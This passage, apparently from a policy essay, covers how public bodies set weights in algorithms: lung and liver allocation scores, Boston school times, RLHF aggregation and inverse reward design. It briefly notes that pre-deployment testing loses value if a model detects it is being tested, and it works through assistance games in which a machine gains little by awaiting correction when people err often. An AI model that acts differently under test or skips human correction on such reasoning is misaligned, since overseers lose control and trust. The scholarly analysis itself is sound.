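The public may also be more tolerant of explicit figures than this research implies. Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, surveyed 1,004 online workers about a policy that balanced risks to life against financial cost. A randomly chosen group also read a cost-benefit argument with figures. The argument did not reduce support for the policy and may have increased it. It made no detectable difference whether the argument came from Congress, a federal agency or an invented trade association. Chen notes that some earlier studies did not give figures for both sides of the trade-off, which may explain the different result. The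 sample was not representative of the public, although Chen found no sign that this explained the result.

### Agreeing without agreeing why

Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that law in a society where people hold conflicting moral views needs incompletely theorized agreements, such as when members of a housing panel choose the same family for different reasons. Judges can agree on who wins a case, and on a modest reason for it, without settling what justice requires. The court can then rule against someone in one case without rejecting his whole view of the world.

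Conversely, people can accept a general phrase without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. Suppose one party would accept a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 on years waited, and another would accept one between 0.5 and 0.8. No number suits both, yet both might vote for a law that tells councils to give waiting time "due weight", because each expects officials to read the phrase its way.

If software needs the exact weight before the law can take effect, the parties may pass no law at all. They also lose the chance to learn from early cases, where they might find that they disagree less than they feared. Calo (2022), in *Modeling Through*, connects this with a 1959 article by the political economist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought officials know too little to work out the best policy from first principles, so they have to set a limited goal, see what goes wrong and adjust. Calo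 worries that computer models could hide value judgements, but he also sees a drawback in Lindblom's method, which makes "guinea pigs" of citizens while the government waits for problems to appear.

The main objection to vague laws is that they leave the choice to unelected officials. Chen describes US statutes that require an agency to consider several factors but do not specify how much weight to give each. In one case, Congress required EPA to reduce pollution that drifts from one state to another but did not specify how to divide responsibility when several states contribute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this gap effectively let EPA choose among reasonable methods. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute is ambiguous, which moved some of these choices to federal judges, who are also unelected.

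The objection is strongest when an agency already uses an optimiser, because someone has then chosen a number whether or not the legislature debated it. The choice of a fairness measure for Smart Check in Amsterdam is an example. It is weaker when officials decide case by case and give reasons, since there may be no number to find and an applicant can challenge the reasons. A vague law can therefore be a real agreement while people apply it, but once software applies it, the agreement covers only the wording, and someone else has decided what the wording leaves open.

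### Asking citizens to rank objectives

Researchers have tried several ways to let the public supply the missing numbers. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) describes an online game about biofuels and road funding. Players first ranked objectives such as carbon emissions and the cost of food. The software then showed them up to three policies, and they picked the one that best suited their ranking. Over two months, 53 people played a total of 241 times. The project had reached many of them through its own contacts. In the biofuels game, the most popular ranking put emissions and food costs joint first, ahead of forests and biodiversity.

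People can easily rank their objectives, but a ranking doesn't show how much of one they would give up for another. In the project's illustration, a policy that scores 10, 8 and 3 on a player's objectives, in order of priority, ranks above one that scores 6, 9 and 5. Sorted strictly by priority, the first policy would also rank above one that scored 9.9, 10 and 10. The method therefore treats any gain on the top objective as outweighing everything below it, which few players can have meant. Tserpes also found that players struggled to compare the policies in the second part of the game.

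### A food charity's algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further and let people build the formula. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The charity wanted help choosing recipients because staff were overloaded and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, since donors are often in wealthier ones.

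The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple taking part together) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, the number of people they served, the time since their last donation and other factors. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed the study, ten said the estimated weights represented them better and five chose their own rules.

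When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Divided among the people in each group, these shares gave each staff member about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation.

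Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-favoured half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

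In a simulation that applied only some of the practical limits staff face, the algorithm sent food to poorer areas and also shortened the drives. Both aims could be improved at once because staff had tended to choose organisations they had recently dealt with. This makes the case a weak test of whether people can agree on a hard trade-off. The participants also all wanted to favour greater need and shorter journeys, and differed mainly over the balance.

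The method assumes that each person has stable weights that the software can find. The estimated weights predicted between 56 and 94 per cent of a participant's answers to 50 new questions. One staff member put more weight on poverty and income when she wrote rules, but more on travel time when she compared organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons. Frisch's interviews had the same problem, because the way an interviewer asks for a weight can change the answer.

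It also assumes that the right people took part. The participants were volunteers, almost all of them white, and none directly represented the people who eat the food. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for those people instead. The researchers left them out partly because the people who eat the food knew little about how the charity worked, and the charity did not have their contact details. A government that designed a benefits formula this way would struggle to defend it to claimants.

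Participants generally thought the process was fair, and eight came to see the charity more favourably. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Nearly everyone was glad that a member of staff would still make the final choice from the algorithm's top twelve recommendations. So the participants agreed on a procedure and on having a person oversee it, but not on the weights.

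Later work has tried to extend such methods. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes a partnership with an international food rescue organisation to make the approach work on a larger scale. Saxena, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, want the public to help decide what a government algorithm is for and how it is designed. That would have given Amsterdam's Participation Council a say on its main objection, which no choice of weights could have resolved.

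### Combining opinions about AI answers

Developers of language models face the problem on a much larger scale. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and software learns a reward that predicts their choices. According to the formula that Stanczak and colleagues give, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

*p* = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

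where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards. This is a reasonable model of one person who sometimes chooses inconsistently. Developers usually fit a single reward to the choices of many people, as though they all wanted the same thing. If people compare every pair of answers equally often, the resulting reward ranks the answers by how often they win, which is the same order as a Borda count.

A count of wins can hide how much is at stake for each person. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model to write letters, and 100 claimants compare a short letter with a fully explained one. Sixty of them value the short letter at 6 and the full one at 5. The other 40 cannot understand the short letter, so they value it at 0 and the full one at 8. If everyone picks the letter they prefer, the short one wins 60 to 40, even though its total value is 360 and the full letter's is 620.

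Inconsistent choices would improve the result. If each claimant's choices followed the formula above, with these values as the rewards, the 60 would pick the short letter only 73 per cent of the time, because they hardly mind which they get. The 40 would almost always pick the full letter, so it would win by about 56 to 44. People's inconsistency shows how strongly they prefer one option, so the more consistent they are, the less their choices reveal about that strength.

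Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get with a ratio they call distortion. It is the highest average value that any model could give its users, divided by the average value of the model that a training method produces, in the worst case. For the letters, the ratio is 620 to 360, or 1.7. They prove that distortion grows as people's choices become more consistent, even with the best possible method, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback has at least about twice the distortion of that method. If developers also keep the model close to its starting version during training, as they usually do, the distortion can be unlimited for some ways of choosing which answers to compare. These worst-case results do not show how much value real systems lose. Like Sen's reply to Arrow, they also assume that one person's gain can be compared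 with another's.

A developer can consult the public without using a formula to combine everyone's views. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its own written rules. The answers mostly matched the rules. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others, so the company still decided which disagreements to act on.

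## Public bodies that wrote their trade-offs into an algorithm

Surveys and small trials can show which weights people might accept. A public body that adopts exact weights has a harder task, because it must apply them to people who lose out and defend them for years. Transplant services in the United States and Britain have managed at least part of this. Boston's school system tried something similar in 2017 and gave up within weeks.

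### A score for people who need a lung

In 2024, 3,710 people joined the US waiting list for a lung transplant, while surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which patients are offered lungs. Its old rules sorted candidates into 36 classes, by criteria such as distance, age and blood type, before comparing how ill they were. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could come behind a healthier one 249 nautical miles away.

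In March 2023 the OPTN replaced these classes with a weighted sum. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) sets out the original weights, and *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (OPTN, 2025) gives the revised ones.

| Factor | Maximum points from March 2023 | Maximum points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
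| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Joining the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Immune system that rejects many donors' organs | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

A separate scale for each factor determines how many of the available points a candidate gets. For urgency, the original scale was

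points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

where *d* is the number of days the candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. Someone with no time left gets all 25 points. Someone who can expect to live for half the year gets 4.2, whereas a straight line would give 12.5. Miller and Alcorn justify the curve as a matter of equity. A lost day takes away a quarter of the remaining time of a person who has four days, but only 1 per cent of the time of a person who has 100.

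Anyone can use the formula to work out how it trades age against urgency. Suppose a 15-year-old is certain to survive the next year without a transplant, and an adult differs only in age and urgency. Under the original weights, the adult ranked higher only if he could expect to live less than about 24 days without a transplant.

### Who chose the weights

The OPTN's lung committee, which includes transplant doctors and patient representatives, developed the formula. The committee first had researchers estimate the weights that the old rules implied, much as economists have done with Dutch tax plans. The OPTN had never done this before. The researchers found that, for adult donors, closeness accounted for 81 per cent of a candidate's priority and medical need for 10 per cent.

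The committee then asked the public to compare the factors in pairs, in an exercise that ended in October 2020, and software converted the answers of the 196 respondents into weights. Respondents wanted about a quarter of the score to depend on survival before a transplant, a quarter on survival after it, 20 per cent on whether the candidate was a child and 10 per cent on closeness. The committee adopted all four figures. It gave past organ donation a weight of 5 per cent instead of the 12 per cent that respondents favoured, because candidates who have donated an organ are very rare and the extra points would have had to come from another factor.

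Miller and Alcorn also report a preference of about 40 per cent for the biological factors that make a patient hard to match. Adding this to the other figures gives more than 100 per cent, so the public's answers do not form one consistent set of weights. The committee settled on 15 per cent for these factors. An analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had suggested that giving more than 10 per cent to blood type alone would overcompensate, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B.

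A simulation showed the committee what different weights on closeness would do. The results below are for equal weights on survival before and after a transplant.

| Weight on closeness | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance, in nautical miles | Lungs likely to need a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 | 81% |
| 10% | 260 | 353 | 79% |
| 15% | 269 | 283 | 73% |
| 20% | 280 | 236 | 69% |

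Choosing 10 per cent rather than 20 per cent saved 20 lives on the waiting list and added 117 nautical miles to the median journey. Frisch used choices like this in his interviews. The OPTN's board then voted on the whole package, which avoided the cycles that can occur when members vote on rival formulas.

The committee also left room for judgement. If a hospital thinks the score misrepresents a patient, it can ask a review board for more points on any factor except closeness.

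### An error in the simulation

The early results were good overall but bad for patients with blood type O. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* compared the first months with the period before. Transplants rose by 15.9 per cent, and the number of people who left the list because they had died or become too sick fell from 52 to 30. But transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276. These patients can safely receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to patients of any blood type.

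In July 2023 the OPTN learned that its simulation had not screened out donors with incompatible blood types, so simulated type O patients could accept lungs that real ones could not. The board approved a new blood type scale on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. The maximum for blood type stayed at 5 points, so the OPTN corrected a factual mistake without reopening the argument about weights. According to the OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, type O patients' transplant rate then rose, and survival six months after a transplant did not change.

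*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) found that the transplant rate had risen by 16 per cent over the first year and waiting-list mortality had fallen by 29 per cent. The simulation had predicted a 40 per cent fall in deaths, which was roughly right, but it had also wrongly predicted a slight fall in the transplant rate. Because these are comparisons over time, a change in donor supply could account for some of the improvement.

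One remaining problem was that about 14.5 per cent of lungs from type O donors went to patients with other blood types, as the lung committee heard in May 2025 (OPTN, 2025). The committee's vice chair was nevertheless encouraged that the new system was meeting its goals.

### The fight over five points

Local organisations recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. They are supposed to follow the ranking but sometimes skip candidates, a practice the OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. Under the new score, offers went to more distant hospitals, and the candidates near the top of the list were spread across more hospitals. One committee member estimated that working through the first 20 or so candidates could take at least 11 hours, by which time a lung might go to waste. Most respondents to the 2020 public exercise gave efficiency a low priority, but people connected with these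 organisations were the exception.

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that skipping had increased after the new score took effect. The board told the lung committee to consider changes. According to OPTN (2025), HRSA officials told the committee that about 15 per cent of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024, that the practice had affected about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list, and that it exposed the system to lawsuits. Committee members replied that skipping had already declined for two months without a rule change. Twelve voted to keep the score as it was and continue monitoring. When asked which change they would prefer if the board required one, nine chose a 15 per cent weight on closeness with a new distance scale, and three abstained.

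Three days later, the board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). It took effect on 7 May 2026.

The change is larger than the rise from 10 to 15 points suggests, because the new scale also falls much faster with distance. Under the old scales, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one at a hospital 400 miles away. Under the new scale, the difference is 9 points, almost twice the maximum for blood type. Suppose these two patients otherwise differ only in urgency, and the nearer one is certain to survive the year. The farther one used to rank higher if she could expect to live for less than about 275 days of that year, but the threshold is now about 102 days.

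Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) describes a study of 3,917 candidates that modelled the new weights. Of the candidates who ranked in the top ten for a lung under the old weights, 23.9 per cent dropped out under the new ones. Patients with type O blood lost more than others. A patient who misses one lung may get the next, so these results do not show how many more people will die. In the committee's simulation, deaths rose slightly under the 15 per cent option, within the margin of error, and more clearly at higher weights.

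HRSA reasonably argues that the published weights mean little if organisations ignore the ranking. An imperfect formula may serve patients better than an ideal one if organisations are more likely to follow it. But that argument requires evidence that the new weights reduce skipping, which was already declining when the board acted.

The procedure caused as much anger as the weights. The original score had gone through two years of published simulations and public comment, whereas the board made this change first and asked for comments afterwards. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' charity, wrote to the OPTN with the support of 17 other groups to ask why it had overridden its own experts. The foundation reports that the main international society of heart and lung transplant specialists also objected. In its public comment on the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution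 Policy*, the American Society of Transplantation was milder, supporting the aim of reducing skipping and asking the OPTN to specify in advance which results would lead it to reconsider. The comment period closed in July 2026, and the emergency weights will lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently.

The OPTN had intended lungs to be the first of several organs with such a score. In 2023 it was developing scores for kidneys, pancreases and livers, and had begun work on hearts. It later paused this work. When the board changed the lung weights in November 2025, it was discussing how to restart the work on other organs.

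### Britain's liver score and its five-year horizon

The United Kingdom's liver scheme ranks most adult patients by how much longer each is likely to live with a particular donor's liver than without it, and has no list of weights for people to dispute. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before 2018 livers went first to the transplant centre for the donor's area, which then chose among its own patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, now offers them to individual patients on a national list.

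Statisticians used past records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival on the list

with both measured over five years. Every year of life within that period counts equally, whoever gains it. Years after the fifth do not count at all.

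In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old can expect to live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, so her score is 1.2 years. A 65-year-old can expect 1.5 years without and 4.2 with, so his score is 2.7 and he gets the liver. If the transplant would eventually give her 25 more years and him 9, a score with no time limit would have put her first. Younger patients are often strong enough to survive for a while on the waiting list, which lowers their score, and the score doesn't count the decades they could gain after those five years.

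Clinicians noticed the pattern. *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023) was part of an exchange about the score in The Lancet. A modelling study by the same group, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024), reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. In its submission to a review of the scheme, PSC Support (2025), a charity for people with a rare liver disease, quotes a passage stating that the score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list than for many younger patients with severe disease.

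The score also achieved much of what its designers wanted. Attia and colleagues found that short-term mortality on the waiting list fell and that death rates became equal across age groups. This could count as a success if the aim is to give each patient the same chance of surviving the wait, but not if it is to have each liver add as many years of life as possible. The designers in effect chose between these aims through a seemingly technical decision about the horizon.

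The American lung committee also had to decide how many years of survival to count, and it did so publicly. It had planned to count only the first year after a transplant, but respondents to its public exercise objected that this was too short. When an analysis found that five-year forecasts were about as reliable as one-year forecasts, the committee switched to five years. Its formula also gives children a large number of points for their age alone, so their priority does not depend on how many years are counted.

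NHS Blood and Transplant updated the scheme's statistical estimates in October 2022 and has continued to publish monitoring reports, one of which covers the first 90 months. In 2025 it sought patients' views as part of a wider review. PSC Support and other patient groups asked it to give more weight to years beyond the fifth, now that more data exist, and to re-examine how age enters the calculation. The five-year limit was still in force when they responded in September 2025, seven years after the scheme began.

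### Ranking people or sharing out places

Both organ schemes use a formula to rank patients, then start at the top. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) calls this hierarchical prioritisation and compares it with weighted prioritisation, in which each group gets a fixed share of the places. The lung score is hierarchical in this sense, even though it contains weights, because no group has a reserved share of lungs.

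Suppose an agency has 20 places in supported housing for three groups of 10, 40 and 50 people, listed from most to least needy. If it fills places in that order, the first group gets 10 places, the second gets the other 10 and the third gets none. If it divides the places by weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the groups get 8, 8 and 4. The table shows each person's chance of a place under both methods, and what happens if the agency loses half its budget.

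| Group | Ranking, 20 places | Weighting, 20 places | Ranking, 10 places | Weighting, 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 100% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 40 people | 25% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 50 people | 0% | 8% | 0% | 4% |

Under ranking, only the second group loses places. Under weighting, everyone's chance halves, and a person in the first group is still ten times as likely to get a place as a person in the third. Moon and Guha prove that under ranking the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. They argue that people may therefore feel more unfairly treated even when the ranking is efficient.

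The two methods also respond differently when more people need help. If the first group grows from 10 to 15 people, ranking still serves all of them, but the second group's chance falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. With fixed weights, only the first group's chance falls, from 80 to 53 per cent.

Weighting can prevent fewer deaths than ranking, which these percentages don't show. Suppose people who miss out face a 50 per cent risk of death in the first group, 10 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third, and a place removes the risk. Twenty places would prevent six deaths on average under ranking and 4.9 under weighting. This favours ranking for organs, provided the predictions are good. If the groups reflect need poorly, as when an American health programme used cost as a proxy for illness, a measurement error can exclude people completely under strict ranking, while weighting leaves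 them some chance.

Moon and Guha use a deliberately simple model, which assumes that everyone within a group has the same chance and leaves places empty if a group is allotted more places than it has members. Real agencies would normally give those places to other people. They can also combine the methods, as Newham did when it ranked most applicants but capped the share of homes for existing tenants with no priority need.

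### Boston's school timetable

Dimitris Bertsimas, one of the MIT researchers who analysed the lung weights, had earlier worked with Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin on school start times in Boston. The city's public schools started at different times so that one bus could serve several of them each morning. Many teenagers started very early, against medical advice about sleep, and some young children finished late in the afternoon. The city wanted secondary schools to start later and primary schools to finish earlier, without spending more on buses.

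These aims conflict. If one bus serves three schools, they might start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. If the secondary school moves from 7:30 to 8:30, another school has to take the early slot or the city has to pay for another bus. When the bus budget is fixed and young children can't finish late, the early slots tend to go to primary schools.

The researchers' software searched for timetables that balanced these aims across the city. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the principles, and the school district published the new times almost at once. The plan would have changed most schools' start times. Most secondary schools would have started later, but some primary schools would have started at 7:15. Parents protested that they could not rearrange work and childcare around the new hours, and the superintendent withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

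Defenders of the software replied that it had done what officials asked. The plan was clearly better than the old timetable on the stated objectives, and the old timetable had also disadvantaged some people, who had got used to it. The software also showed officials a previously hidden trade-off between better hours for teenagers and very early mornings for some younger children.

But the protests also suggest that the objective was incomplete, even though the algorithm optimised it well. A family that has arranged its life around a 9:30 start loses something when the time moves by two hours, even if the new time would have suited it equally well from the beginning. Parents evidently cared far more about that loss than the plan allowed for. The city could have limited how far any school's time moved in one year, or paid for more buses to soften the change, but either would have made the plan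 worse on its original objectives. The committee had voted for general aims on which nearly everyone could agree, without settling the trade-off the algorithm was meant to optimise, and Boston's families learned how those aims would affect them only when the times appeared.

A narrower project by the same team lasted longer. Their routing software kept school times fixed and searched for cheaper bus routes. In 2019 they reported that it had saved the city about $5 million a year and let it run 50 fewer buses.

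### What the lasting schemes share

The lung score, the liver score and Boston's bus routes each have a narrow purpose. Organ patients all need a transplant, and survival is a large part of what everyone involved cares about. A school timetable affects sleep, wages, childcare and after-school jobs, and no common measure covers them all.

The organ schemes also belong to permanent bodies that collect results and can change the formula. The OPTN corrected its blood-type error within about three months of discovering it. Boston presented a new timetable for the whole city at once, and when parents rejected it, officials had no smaller version to fall back on.

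The organ scores may have lasted for less flattering reasons. A donated lung has to go to someone within hours, so critics of one formula must propose another way to choose. By contrast, Boston could keep its old timetable, and Amsterdam could return to caseworkers when it abandoned Smart Check. Parents can also turn out for a public meeting more easily than people waiting for a transplant.

A scheme's survival also doesn't show that people agree with its weights. The lung committee and the OPTN's board disagree about how much distance should count, and younger liver patients had little say in the five-year horizon. The transplant services do have an accepted authority that can set the numbers, although in the United States that authority has been under strain since the board overrode its experts without first consulting patients. Three cases, two of them about organs, cannot establish a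 general rule. A better test would also include formulas that had a narrow purpose, a standing committee and regular reviews, but that public bodies abandoned anyway.

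## How to govern with an objective that is known to be incomplete

The OPTN corrected its blood-type scale within months because its staff were watching the results. Other public bodies can also assume that their objectives are incomplete, as contracts are, and prepare for the resulting mistakes. This matters more as optimisers become more capable, because they find errors in their objectives that weaker ones would miss.

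### Several measures and unannounced tests

A second measure helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the earlier job-training example, a programme that scored 4 had an expected value of only 2, because the scores contained as much error as value. If a programme averages 4 over two independent evaluations, its expected value is 2.7, and over four evaluations it is 3.2. But if half the variance of the error comes from a cause shared by every evaluation, such as coaching for tests, the expected value stays below 2.7 however many evaluations the government runs.

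How the government combines the scores also matters. Suppose again that a misplaced decimal point adds 100 to one score in every 1,000. If the government averages two evaluations, one such mistake still adds 50, enough to put a useless programme at the top. Ranking programmes by the lower of their two scores is safer, because both evaluations would have to contain the mistake. Among 10,000 programmes, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that this happens to any of them, but the government has to evaluate every programme twice.

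Audits cost less if the government concentrates on the highest-scoring programmes. Checking the top 20 would find all ten misplaced decimals, whereas a random sample of 100 would probably find none. Some checks still have to be random, because auditing only the top scorers cannot find a good programme that scored too low, or a claimant whom an agency wrongly refused. Supervised retests in Chicago and patient surveys in England both exposed problems that did not appear in the official figures, but neither shows how much gaming a regular audit would prevent.

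Unannounced tests make it harder for firms to prepare only for the test. Suppose a manufacturer saves £2 million by ignoring pollution in one of ten driving conditions, and the regulator tests one condition at random. The manufacturer has a one in ten chance of getting caught, so the fine must exceed £20 million to outweigh the saving. The regulator can publish the emissions limit and keep only the test conditions secret, so that firms still know what the law requires. Firms must also believe that the regulator would carry out its threatened penalty, and EPA could hardly have halted most US production of truck engines.

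A regulator can also test decision-making software before it makes any decisions. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) point out in *Regulating Algorithms* that a trained algorithm is a mathematical object that people can examine under controlled conditions, while a human official's discretion usually can't be examined this way in advance. Testing can be expensive, because the regulator may need the training data and has to understand a complex system. The regulator can save money by setting rules for the algorithm in advance and checking compliance only if harm appears, but that check comes too late to prevent the harm. Early testing is also much less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested.

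### Asking for enough instead of the most

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisfice" for choosing an option that is good enough. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his statement that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". An optimiser may well be able to maximise, so its designers have to specify when it should stop.

In Neth's example of a society with two valued attributes, *x* and *y*, maximising *x* alone lowers their total from 6 to 4.25. If the optimiser is instead told to raise *x* from 3 to 3.5 and otherwise change as little as possible, it can leave *y* at 3, and the total rises to 6.5, close to the best possible 6.64. A target of 4 would bring no gain, because *y* would have to fall to 2. A government that does not measure *y* has no direct way to tell that 3.5 is a good target and 4 is not.

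Another method is to choose at random among the options that score well. With the misplaced decimals, a random choice from the 100 highest-scoring programmes has an expected value of 2.4, while the single highest scorer has an expected value of about 1.5. If the evaluations contained no errors, choosing at random would reduce the expected value from 3.9 to 2.7. The method therefore makes sense only when the government has reason to distrust the highest scores.

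Lowering the stakes for people involves a similar choice. Cheating in Chicago rose when test results began to matter more, which suggests that lower stakes would reduce it. But English ambulance services missed their eight-minute target for years, until managers could lose their jobs for failing. Limits on change also have drawbacks, since a cap on how far Boston's school start times could move would have kept many teenagers on early starts for longer.

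### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that software treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. Software is normally built to treat its objective as a complete statement of what to pursue.

The method begins with an assumption about designers: they tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they test. In mathematical form,

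P(written objective | true objective) ∝ e^(*βv*)

where *v* is the value, judged by the true objective, of the results that the written objective produces in those tests. The number *β* represents the designer's skill. If it is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows she becomes more likely to write the best objective available.

Suppose a council can choose formula A, which favours overcrowded households, or formula B, which favours households that have waited a long time. It tries both on last year's vacant homes and chooses A. If the council cares more about overcrowding, A's results are worth 3 to it and B's are worth 1. If it cares more about waiting, A's are worth 1 and B's are worth 3. With *β* at 1, a council that cares more about overcrowding would choose A with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent, and one that cares more about waiting would choose A with probability 12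 per cent. Software that initially treated the two priorities as equally likely should now assign a probability of 88 per cent to the council caring more about overcrowding.

Some of this year's vacant homes contain asbestos, while none of last year's did. Formula A has no term for asbestos, so an ordinary optimiser would ignore it. But last year A would have produced the same results whether or not the council wanted to keep tenants away from asbestos. The software therefore can't infer from the choice of A whether the council cares about asbestos, and should remain as unsure about that as it was at the start.

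The software still needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose letting one of these homes is worth 5 if the council does not mind the asbestos and −20 if it does, and the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that the council minds. The average is 2.5, so software that maximises the average will let the home. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the software plan for the worst case among the objectives it considers plausible, so it would leave the home empty.

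They tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, and her objective did not mention lava. The robot then crossed a new map that was 5 per cent lava. A robot that treated the objective as evidence of what she wanted entered the lava less often than one that took it literally. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings for lava, and one of those readings matched the target's. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors confirmed, much as a careful government would rank programmes by the lower of two scores.

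Both robots did worse when software had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot suffered because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target, much as a housing office might record a dangerous home as safe if its forms had no box for asbestos. The sorting also complicated the link between the sensor readings and the designer's objective, which made it harder for the cautious robot to infer what to be unsure about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Their method also requires the software to include the true objective, or something close to it, among those it considers, and it assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic.

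A designer can provide more evidence of the true objective by writing a separate objective for each of several situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these objectives, assuming that each depends only on the true objective and the situation it was written for. If the council tested its formulas on a second set of homes, with the same values as before, and again chose A, the software's confidence would rise from 88 to 98 per cent. But if the council had copied its first choice, the second would add no evidence.

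### Learning what people want, and which people

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls it a mistake to build machines that pursue fixed objectives. He proposes machines that pursue people's preferences while remaining unsure what those are. The machines would learn about these preferences from evidence such as commands, requests, choices and even inaction. In the mathematical version, called an assistance game, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is.

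Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it assigns a plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If the person can stop the bad plan and always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 8. If the machine were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. The advantage also depends on the person's judgement. If she were wrong 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 3.2, and the machine would do better to go ahead.

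Russell also expects a machine of this kind to change as little as possible when it does not know what people value. He lists several unsolved problems. A machine that assumed people always act rationally would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, and a machine might shape them to be easier to satisfy.

Computation is another obstacle. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that exact solutions to assistance games are generally too hard to compute. They identify a class of games that a machine can solve because the person's first action reveals the goal, and demonstrate it with building blocks. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses more complex games, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing the plan. Neither example covers the situation of a housing office, which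 serves thousands of people who want the same homes rather than one person who wants one building.

When an objective covers many people, its designers must first decide how to combine their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) mentions two common rules, which maximise either the total benefit or the benefit to the worst-off person. If one plan gives three people 9, 9 and 0, and another gives each of them 5, maximising the total selects the first plan, while maximising the benefit to the worst-off person selects the second. More evidence about the three people's preferences would not settle which rule to use.

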